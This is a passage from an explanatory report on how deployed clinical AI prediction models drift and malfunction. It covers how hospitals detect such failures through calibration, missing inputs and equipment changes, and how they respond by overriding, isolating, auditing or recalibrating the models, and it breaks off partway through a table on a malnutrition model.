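# Recalibrating, auditing, overriding and isolating AI systems that malfunction after deployment

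## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to malfunction?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, to read scans, to draft clinical notes and, in some devices, to choose a treatment. A system that worked well at first can later start producing wrong outputs without crashing, because the patients, the equipment, working practices or the surrounding software have changed. Hospitals and manufacturers have four main ways to respond. They can recalibrate the system by adjusting its outputs until predicted risks match what happens to patients. They can have it audited externally by people who neither built it nor are responsible for its use. A clinician can override a single output while the system keeps running. The hospital can also isolate the system so that its outputs no longer affect care.

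The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers generally lock a device's model once it is on the market, so the model stays the same while the hospital around it changes.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim on the label. This definition can cover a model that runs without technical faults but gives wrong predictions. It is hard to apply to a single prediction, however, as *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains. If a device predicts an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be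 healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill, it is malfunctioning, but no single patient's chart would show this.

### One risk score, from the chart to the bedside

The Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score that hundreds of hospitals use, depends on many parts working together. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied it in four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the software used 31 clinical measures from a patient's electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100. A higher score meant a higher risk of a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death in hospital. When the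 score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician received an alert with instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The alert did not require any particular action for the patient.

The hospital chose a cutoff of 65 after testing the score on 6,232 of its own patients. At that cutoff, about one in five alerts preceded a real deterioration, and the alerts caught about one in five deteriorations. Most alerts were therefore false even when the system worked properly, so a false alert alone is not evidence of a malfunction. The alert and the meeting still seem to have helped. Gallo and colleagues estimated that, for patients right at the threshold, they reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1 points, though deaths did not clearly fall.

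Problems can start with the data a system receives. Clinical leads interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that staff often chart abnormal vital signs after the fact. A score that recalculates every 15 minutes is then using outdated vital signs. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* names late and inconsistent charting as one reason common early warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of events.

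Clinicians seldom see the code that connects the patient record to the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, feature definitions, data interfaces and software dependencies among the things that can change an output while the trained model stays the same. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting a test in a different unit and nobody updates the mapping, the model can receive a plausible number and compute a plausible but wrong score.

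When patients are treated if a model's score passes a fixed threshold, a modest shift in scores can cause a large change in who gets treated. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK medicines and devices regulator. It notes that a model can go on ranking patients correctly while the share above the treatment threshold changes substantially. In one evaluation it cites, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an unchanged breast-screening AI called women back.

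Alerts also have to reach the right people. Babic and colleagues found two FDA reports about a remote monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Alerts can also go to staff who aren't involved in a patient's care if the record lists the care team incompletely. People complain when alerts fire too often, but *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that when alerts fire too seldom, the problem can go undetected for long periods. A common cause of alerts firing too seldom is a change to data codes or modules outside the alert itself.

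The last step depends on a person, and it can fail even when the software works correctly. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that physicians ignore because they find it useless. Nobody thinks of this as a malfunction, so it goes unreported.

### Visible and silent failure

Some failures are obvious to everyone on the ward because the score field goes blank or the program returns an error, and staff go back to their own judgement. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes a silent failure as a state in which predictions continue although the inputs and outputs no longer match their clinical meaning. Silent failures are more dangerous than obvious ones because staff have no reason to stop relying on the system.

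*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) contrasts "soft" failure, a gradual decline as the data shift, with sudden "hard" failure, which a single corrupt or extreme input can trigger. A hard failure may go unnoticed. For example, a system given an unreadable image may produce a confident wrong answer that looks like any other.

An AI model can run without technical faults for years while performing poorly the whole time, so checking that the software is running catches only some malfunctions. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework in use at Stanford Health Care, which distinguishes between system integrity (uptime, runtime errors, side effects of other IT changes), performance and impact.

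In silent mode, which is unrelated to silent failure, a hospital runs a model on live data without showing the outputs to clinicians. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends a period of silent mode as a test before launch.

### When the ranking holds and the numbers do not

A risk model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 10% of patients given a 10% risk should have the event.

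A hypothetical model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups and predicts that they have an average 10% risk of an event. At launch, 10% of the patients have the event. Two years later, among 1,000 patients with the same scores, only 5% do.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events at launch | Events two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 15 |
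| All (average 10%) | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The model still ranks the patients in the same, correct order, with the highest event rate in the 60% group and the lowest in the 5% group. The AUROC falls only from 0.74 to 0.73, but every prediction is now twice the true risk. If the hospital sends an alert at 15%, it flags 200 patients, 150 of whom have a true risk of only 10%. With accurate predictions, it would flag 50. A quality team that monitored only the AUROC would miss the problem. Kopanitsa reports the same pattern in working hospital systems, with calibration worsening first.

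The changes that cause this are called drift. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, as when a hospital applies a model built on elderly patients to younger ones. Target drift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, for example during an outbreak. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same measurements carry a different risk. The table shows concept drift, because the patients' scores are the same but each score now goes with half the risk. Rotalinti and colleagues note that in practice several kinds often occur together, and that working out how much each contributes to a decline is an unsolved problem.

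The drop from 10% to 5% might even be good news. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) describes a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to fall in the last year of study. The hospital could interpret that as better care or as worsening calibration. An effective alert produces the same pattern, because staff prevent some of the events the model predicted. Halving the predictions would then be a mistake, because the risk stays low only while staff keep responding to the alert.

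Malfunctions also take time to detect because of label lag, the delay between a prediction and the recording of its true outcome. Among the four systems in Kopanitsa's study, the lag was 24 to 72 hours for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed outpatient diagnosis. Until those outcomes are recorded, nobody can fill in the last column of the table, and the hospital has to rely on indirect signs such as missing or late input data.

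### What each response can repair, and who controls it

An override is the fastest response. A physician can disregard a high score in seconds if the patient is plainly well. But this corrects only one decision and leaves the system unchanged for the next patient. It also doesn't help when the system fails to raise an alert, because there is no output to reject.

Isolation can take minutes if someone has the authority and means to do it. It stops wrong outputs from reaching patients but doesn't repair the system. The hospital also loses the system's benefits and needs a fallback, which is the procedure, older model or human work that takes over. Isolation differs from suspension, in which the hospital stops using a system until someone clears it to return. An isolated model may keep running in silent mode so that engineers can compare its predictions with outcomes while they look for the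 fault. Rotalinti and colleagues would consider temporary suspension for sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system, and planned recalibration for slow, small drift in a screening tool.

Recalibration requires observed outcomes, so label lag limits how quickly it can be done. Halving each prediction in the table would correct the numbers but leave the patients in the same order, so this kind of repair cannot help a model that can no longer rank patients correctly. It also cannot restore missing vital signs or deliver a lost alert.

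An external audit is usually even slower, because outsiders first need access to the data and the outcomes. It is useful for finding faults that the people responsible have missed or have reason to overlook, but someone else must then act on the findings.

The manufacturer controls the model, its updates and the claims on its label, and regulatory guidance makes it mainly responsible for managing drift. The hospital controls the data feeds and alert routing, and decides which wards use the tool and whether to keep using it. These choices can greatly affect how well the tool works. When Vanderbilt extended a suicide-risk model to a much broader population, the number of patients staff had to screen to find one true case rose from a monthly median of 19 to 136, while it stayed near 22 in the original population.

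A hospital can update a model it built itself, but *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that the licence for a purchased model may forbid local recalibration. The hospital may then have the data needed to fix a problem but no right to use them for that purpose, so it can only pause the tool and notify the owner. Many hospitals are also poorly placed to notice problems. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* relied on ad hoc monitoring, and one informatics chief recalled that there had been none about five years earlier.

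Clinicians can override an AI tool, and they may notice that it is failing before any monitor does. Their overrides are more useful when someone collects them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams review clusters of overrides every week or month, along with incident reports and recent software changes.

Regulators authorise devices and enforce the manufacturer's duties, but they do not usually monitor performance continuously. Their reporting rules suit failures that affect one patient at a time. US manufacturers must report a malfunction if its recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury, while hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Babic and colleagues conclude that drift fits none of these categories. If the label specifies only that the model ranks patients well by risk,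 a model with doubled risk estimates may still meet its specifications, and whether it has malfunctioned depends on what "as intended" means.

### Risk scores, image readers, generative tools and devices that act

The four responses suit risk scores best because the output is a number, the outcome usually becomes known, and a clinician decides on treatment after seeing the score.

Image readers, which mark or classify findings on scans, are the largest share of FDA-authorised healthcare AI, and most of those in use lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). Their output depends heavily on the scanner, so repairing one may mean setting a new decision threshold for each version of the scanner's software. A radiologist who reads the same image provides a running check on the AI. If the AI reports normal chest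 X-rays alone, that check disappears and nobody can override the reports that go unreviewed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of these X-rays.

Generative tools produce text, such as a summary of a patient's record, so there is often no predicted risk to recalibrate. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that hospitals cannot simply monitor these tools as they do older models, because the distance between a new case and the training data is a much weaker guide to how well the tools will perform. Their behaviour can also change when the patients have not, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists updates to the model, its instructions, its tools and the record templates it reads as possible causes. Some hospitals may use a second AI system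 to grade the first one's output, but the second system can change too, so a falling grade may reflect a fault in either. Overriding a generative tool also takes more work, because the clinician has to find the wrong sentence in a fluent page.

A device that acts on the patient may do so without a person checking its output first. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), which covers algorithms that choose interventions for patients as data come in, warns that failures can spread rapidly and silently, and calls for fallback methods alongside monitoring. Switching such a device off can also do harm if it stops a treatment midway, so designers need to choose in advance a safe state, meaning the condition that does the least harm when the system fails. The same problem is more acute in robotics. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that detecting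 an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late for safe intervention. It asks designers to give every monitored condition a required response, a deadline and a responsible authority, and to keep safety-critical protection on the machine itself in case remote monitoring fails.

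## How do working clinical systems go wrong, and what shows it first?

A model that nobody changes often loses its calibration before it loses its ability to rank patients. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict a sudden loss of kidney function from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before, but they came to overpredict risk. The overprediction kept growing in the regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, but stayed small and stable in the neural network and in the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

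*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUROC stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. By the end, a model that kept predicting the original rate would have overstated the average risk by about a quarter. The falling rate pushed all seven models toward overstating risk. They drifted by different amounts because the links between risk factors and kidney injury also changed, which affected some methods more than others.

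*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) extended the comparison to deaths within 30 days of admission, where a regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. Simpler methods can therefore also resist drift.

A later study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), examined whether such drift matters in models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two hospitals through the COVID-19 pandemic. The AUROCs were stable, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The researchers weighed correctly flagged patients against false alarms at a range of thresholds and found no loss of clinical usefulness. A calibration error may change no decisions if few patients are near the threshold.

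Davis and colleagues traced drift to changes in the patients and in how often they fell ill. Kopanitsa also examined the data feeds and found that gaps and delays in them tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients did.

### Four unchanged systems

Kopanitsa followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted which inpatients would go to intensive care within 24 hours, System B predicted sepsis, System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose model, thresholds or intended use changed during the study, so a model update could not explain a decline in performance.

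For each system, Kopanitsa compared validation results from before launch with results from the first six months of use and from the months after that. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and a lower value means that predictions are too extreme, so high risks are overestimated and low risks are underestimated. The calibration intercept is ideally 0, and by the usual convention a negative value means that predictions are too high on average.

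| System | Measure | Validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | Slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| | Intercept | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| | Intercept | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.41 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | Slope | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
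| | Intercept | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| D: outcome from scans | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | Slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| | Intercept | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.19 |

Early in use, the calibration slope fell more than the AUROC, most clearly in Systems A and B. In the first six months, their slopes fell by 0.13, while their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error. The result also holds when Kopanitsa counts only the first three months as early use. Over those three months, the slope fell by an average of 0.08 across the four systems and the AUROC by 0.01. Taken by itself, System A's final intercept of −0.36 would mean that patients given a 10% risk had a true risk of about 7%.

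System D is an exception. Its AUROC fell the most of the four, by 0.07, and its slope fell the least. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated this problem and might have wrongly tried to fix it by recalibrating.

The outcome rate varied by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any system, so the falling event rate that Davis and colleagues found can explain little of this decline. Kopanitsa therefore tested other explanations, using regressions that related each month's calibration slope to that month's missingness (the share of expected inputs that were unavailable when the model ran), latency (how late the data arrived), and changes in the availability of particular inputs.

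Missing inputs had the most consistent link with poor calibration. On a standardised scale where 0 means no association, the figures were −0.42 for System A, −0.38 for B, −0.24 for C and −0.21 for D. Late data had a clear link in every system except C. In System D, changes in which inputs were available had the strongest link, at −0.37. The figures for patient demographics were all between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Systems A and B also recorded how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, which had no clear link with calibration.

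The gaps in the data followed the hospital's daily routine. Systems A and B were increasingly missing recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and form fields that staff fill in as they complete their work. In System C, laboratory results came late, and in System D, the software sometimes missed some measurements when extracting them from a scan.

Kopanitsa reports that missing and late data "precede or co-evolve" with the loss of calibration, so in some periods the two worsened together. Even then, a hospital would have seen the data problems first, because it can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs but has to wait for outcomes to calculate calibration. Much of the early warning therefore comes from the delay in outcomes, and the warning would be shortest for System A, whose outcomes arrived soonest.

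It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere, because all four systems belonged to one organisation. Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so outsiders cannot check whether one product or a local IT project explains the pattern. The study also shows only an association between data gaps and miscalibration. Both grew over the same two years, and any two things that grow together will correlate. The main analysis adjusted for time, and the link remained when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, but monthly observations of four systems gave fewer than 100 data points. Kopanitsa did not measure harm to patients. The study also did not test an alarm based on missing data, so it gives no estimate of how many false warnings a hospital would have to investigate for each true one.

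### How a gap in the data becomes a wrong score

A model at the University Hospital of Bern shows how missing data could cause such errors. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard record of every use of a medical AI model. They tested it in four deployments. In Bern they logged BEACON, which estimates every five minutes an intensive care patient's risk of circulatory or respiratory failure. One of its inputs is the blood level of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

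Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, so the correct score was high in every case. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Clinicians order tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to predict lower risk when there was no recent test. A clinician who saw the score fall could easily conclude that the patient was improving.

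BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before launch and found only a small one. But they had left out the times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, when the effect is strongest. The fault was therefore present from the start, and it matters more often when staff order fewer tests. If a ward begins testing less, the scores will get worse even though the model and the patients are the same.

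The evidence from Bern is limited because this comparison included only 72 patients. Patients without recent tests may also have looked healthier in other ways, which would explain part of the difference.

The model may also change the data it relies on. Clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms, compared with 60% at randomly chosen moments. They may have been responding to the alarm or may have noticed the deterioration themselves.

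### A new test kit and a software upgrade

Equipment can change a model's inputs without causing any missing values. Noori and colleagues describe a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation that uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay in the coming year. Nurses contact the patients at highest risk first. The model uses 48 inputs, including the patient's latest lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) result. LDH is an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood.

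In March 2023 Clalit switched all its LDH testing to a new kit. The monitoring system, which tracks the model's inputs, detected a shift in LDH values in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. The shift was gradual because the model used each patient's most recent result, so the new kit affected a patient's score only after their next test. The values were still drifting 18 months later.

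To estimate the effect, Noori and colleagues reran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. By 18 months, nearly 10% of patients' risk scores would have shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than 1 point. Most of these errors are tiny, and the simulation does not show that any patient missed a nurse's call or came to harm. They note that a similar shift in a more important input could have mattered more.

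The case supports monitoring inputs. Because the model predicts events over a full year, Clalit could not have known the complete outcomes of the first patients tested with the new kit until March 2024, but the input monitor detected the change within a few months. A weakness of this kind of monitoring is that an alarm does not show whether the change affects anyone's care, so someone has to investigate and rerun the model.

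A software upgrade can cause a much more abrupt failure. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes the mammography upgrade that tripled the recall rate of an unchanged breast-screening AI. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. They still looked ordinary to radiologists, but the AI gave them higher scores, so many more passed the fixed threshold for recall. New thresholds for each software version brought the rate back down. The AI was reading past mammograms in a research evaluation, so no women were affected, but in routine use the extra recalls would have overwhelmed the clinic.

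This kind of failure is easy to notice because the recall rate is available immediately and the jump is large. The College recommends tracking how often an AI flags an abnormality and how often it disagrees with radiologists, since both can be measured before a diagnosis is confirmed. For example, it suggests that a department should review the cases if disagreement over collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% over two audits.

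The problem persists in newer systems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a trial run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, in which the AI did not affect care. Its scores shifted from those in earlier tests on stored images, and the threshold needed recalibrating.

An update to the AI itself can be harder to notice. The College describes an audit of a tool that measures lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that doctors monitor for growth. The audit ran the same scans through the versions from before and after an update. The two versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and for about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up. The audit does not show which version was right, but a doctor comparing measurements from before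 and after the update could mistake the software change for growth. The total number of patients flagged might stay much the same, so a hospital may find such a fault only by running old scans through both versions.

### Five causes and their first signs

These cases suggest five causes of failure, which differ in how quickly they act and in what a hospital is likely to notice first.

| Cause | How fast it acts | What usually shows it first |
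|---|---|---|
| Patients | Over years as a population ages; within days in an epidemic or a storm | A change in patients' ages, diagnoses or clinics |
| Equipment | At once for new images; over months if the model uses stored results | A shift in one input, or in scores from one machine |
| Recording practice | Usually over months; at once if a form changes | Missing and late inputs |
| Treatment | Usually over years; within weeks for a new disease | Often nothing until outcomes are known |
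| Software | On the day of the update | A jump in scores, alerts or missing inputs |

Kopanitsa's study supports the entry for recording practice, but the entries for equipment and software rest mainly on single cases. Deciding statistically when a shift is large enough to trigger an alarm is a separate problem.

A change in patients can be sudden and affect only a small group. Noori and colleagues also logged a model at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. During severe weather, the rate of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points. The model's AUROC, normally only 0.65, fell by as much as 0.08, which left it little better than chance.

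The same model predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 58%. Evening clinics saw a different mix of patients, with far more women's health appointments. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of predictions, so even an error this large barely affects the overall figures. Kopanitsa's weak result for demographics could hide similar problems, because it relied on broad measures of the whole patient population.

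Changes in treatment are the hardest to detect from a model's inputs. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

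The predictions rose because patients were older and had more risk factors, but deaths fell because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Those improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. A hospital that monitored only the inputs would have seen sicker patients and expected more deaths, so it would have missed that the model was increasingly wrong. Kopanitsa recommends using data gaps as the early warning and outcomes as later confirmation, but that would not work here because only the outcomes revealed the problem.

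For heart surgery the delay did little damage, since deaths in hospital are known fairly soon and the drift took years. The delay is more serious when treatment changes faster than outcomes arrive. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether patients admitted with COVID-19 in New York would survive for 28 days. During the first wave, the patients, their treatment and their chances of survival were all changing, and the models were less well calibrated for later patients than for those used to build them. A hospital had to wait four weeks to check each prediction, and by then its doctors could be treating new patients differently.

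## How is a drifting model recalibrated?

Before adjusting a model, a hospital should check whether the fault lies in the model or in its input data. If a laboratory has changed its units or staff have adopted new diagnosis codes, engineers can correct the data feed without changing the model. If they recalibrate the model to the faulty feed instead, it will be wrong again once the feed is fixed. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises teams to fix such upstream errors first. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats retraining as an option after the cause of a shift has been investigated, rather than as an automatic response.

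If the data feed is sound and the predictions still don't match what happens to patients, repairs range from changing one number to building a new model. Larger repairs correct more kinds of error, but they require data from a larger number of recent patients with known outcomes.

### Shifting the intercept

The smallest repair raises or lowers every prediction together by changing the model's intercept, the constant that sets its overall level of risk. Statisticians call this recalibration in the large. They make the change on the scale of log-odds, or logits, where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

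logit p′ = a + logit p

Here p is the old prediction, p′ is the new one, and a is the shift. The analyst chooses a so that the average new prediction equals the event rate among recent patients. Working in log-odds keeps every result between 0% and 100%, whereas doubling a 60% risk would give 120%.

A shift of −0.75 multiplies each patient's odds by about 0.47. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 0.111, which become 0.052, or a 5% risk. A patient with a 30% risk has odds of 0.429, which become 0.202, or a 17% risk. If the hospital sends an alert at 20%, the second patient no longer triggers one, and only patients whose old score was above about 35% still do.

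Every patient's log-odds move by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The alerts change because the scores moved while the threshold stayed at 20%. Whether to change the threshold depends on why the hospital chose 20%. If clinicians chose it because treatment does more good than harm above a true risk of 20%, it should stay, and the lost alerts were for patients who did not need them. If they chose it to get a manageable number of alerts, they can lower it to about 10.6%, which flags exactly the same patients as before.

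### Correcting predictions that are too extreme

An intercept shift cannot help when high predictions are further off than low ones. The hypothetical model described earlier has this problem, because its predictions are all twice the true risk. Logistic recalibration estimates a second number, the slope b, which multiplies the old log-odds:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

A slope below 1 draws the predictions closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. For the hypothetical model, the best intercept shift is −0.89. The best logistic recalibration has an intercept of −1.13 and a slope of 0.85.

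| Original prediction | True risk | After intercept shift | After logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 38% | 31% |

Both corrections predict the right total of 50 events among 1,000 patients, but the shift still overstates the sickest group's risk by 8 percentage points. The slope b is the calibration slope that Kopanitsa tracked, so System A's final value of 0.71 was also the slope needed to recalibrate it.

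Logistic recalibration also keeps patients in the same order, as long as b is positive. It therefore cannot help if one of the model's inputs has come to mean something different. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual inputs. The intensive care model in Bern, for example, gave very low scores to deteriorating patients who had had no recent lactate test. Logistic recalibration uses only the final score, so it would give such a patient the same new risk as a stable patient with the same score.

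### Isotonic regression

Some models are wrong only in part of their range, for example too high in the middle and accurate at both ends. Isotonic regression can correct this because it does not assume any particular formula. The software sorts recent patients by score and finds where a higher-scoring group had fewer events than the group below it. It merges those groups until the event rate never falls as the score rises, then uses each group's observed rate as its new prediction. The new predictions therefore rise in steps. No two patients swap places, but patients on the same step receive the same risk, which can slightly weaken the ranking.

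The method has to estimate the height of every step, so it needs more data than logistic recalibration, and on a small sample the steps can reflect chance variation. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested the method on five models that detect chronic kidney disease, fitting the staircases to just 60 patients from a hospital in India. On 61 other patients from the same data, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was at most 2.2 percentage points in four of the five models.

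Eniolade then applied the best version of each model to 97 patients in Boston, and the gap grew to between 68 and 76 points. The test was deliberately harsh, since only 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, compared with 62.5% of the Indian patients, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing. The models also ranked the Boston patients at best slightly better than chance, which recalibration could not have fixed. Still, the result shows that a model that fits one population almost perfectly may fit another badly.

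Logistic recalibration can fail on small samples too. When Eniolade used the same 60 patients for Platt scaling, which applies logistic recalibration to a model's raw scores, one model's gap rose from 3 points to 31.

### Refitting or replacing the model

Refitting keeps the model's inputs but re-estimates the weight of each from recent patients. It can correct the effect of a single input, so it can improve the model's ranking of patients, which the smaller repairs cannot. But it requires estimating many more numbers, and it discards what the developers learned from the original patients, who may have been far more numerous. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that a model retrained on recent patients can fit them too closely and may work no better than a recalibrated one.

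Neural networks are also at risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at handling older cases as it trains on new ones. Guan and colleagues are particularly concerned about rare conditions and small groups of patients, because a network that forgets them will misjudge similar patients in future. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases into the new training data or by freezing important parts of the network.

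Replacing a drifting model allows new inputs and a different kind of model. Each month, Public Health Scotland calculates a SPARRA score for almost everyone in the country, which estimates their risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Version 3 had kept the same coefficients since 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 using the records of 4.8 million people. The AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, but the 50,000 people ranked highest by version 4 included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3. Small gains in ranking can matter when a service covers a whole country, though few hospitals have nearly this much data.

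### Choosing the smallest repair that is enough

A refitted model almost always matches the patients used to refit it better than the old model did, even if nothing has really changed. An analyst who simply picks the best fit will therefore choose the largest repair every time. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating*, proposed a way to avoid this for logistic regression models. The analyst sets a significance level, usually 5%, and makes up to three comparisons:

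1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the refitted model is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the intercept shift. If it is not significantly better, use the shift.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with logistic recalibration. If it is not significantly better, use logistic recalibration. If it is, use the refitted model.

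Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the refitted model and allows for that model's extra adjustable coefficients. The fixed order keeps the chance of an unnecessary update close to 5%. In simulations by Vergouwe and colleagues, the chance rose to 7% or 8% with only five events per coefficient.

They tried the procedure on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to be important). Its developers had used hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in a Rotterdam screening programme. The refitted model was far better than the original, but not significantly better than an intercept shift of 2.58 (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the shift. Refitting would have given worse calibration in new patients than the shift, with an expected calibration slope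 of 0.86 compared with 1.01. The slope fell to 0.76 when the researchers refitted the model on only the first 100 men.

The procedure tends to select larger repairs when it has more data, even when they achieve little. For a model of death after brain injury, it selected a full refit on 822 patients, although this raised the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.85. For a model of serious infection in children with fever, it selected a refit on 2,019 patients that raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that procedures of this kind test for statistical rather than clinical significance. They also don't check whether the selected repair makes the model good enough to use.

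The procedure prevents many needless changes. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports that when analysts ran it every quarter, 24 times in all, it kept the current model 12 times, shifted the intercept 3 times, selected logistic recalibration 4 times and refitted the model 5 times.

### The malnutrition model at Mount Sinai

Mount Sinai has used a model called MUST-Plus in five of its hospitals since 2020. Each day it estimates the probability that an inpatient is malnourished, using data such as body mass index, blood tests and length of stay. Dietitians use the estimates to decide whom to see first. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions with the dietitians' diagnoses.

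The model ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it greatly overestimated how many were malnourished. The researchers fitted two corrections using data from nearly 50,000 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022, then tested the corrections on 17,278 patients admitted in the first nine months of 2023.

| Measure | Original | Intercept shift | Logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
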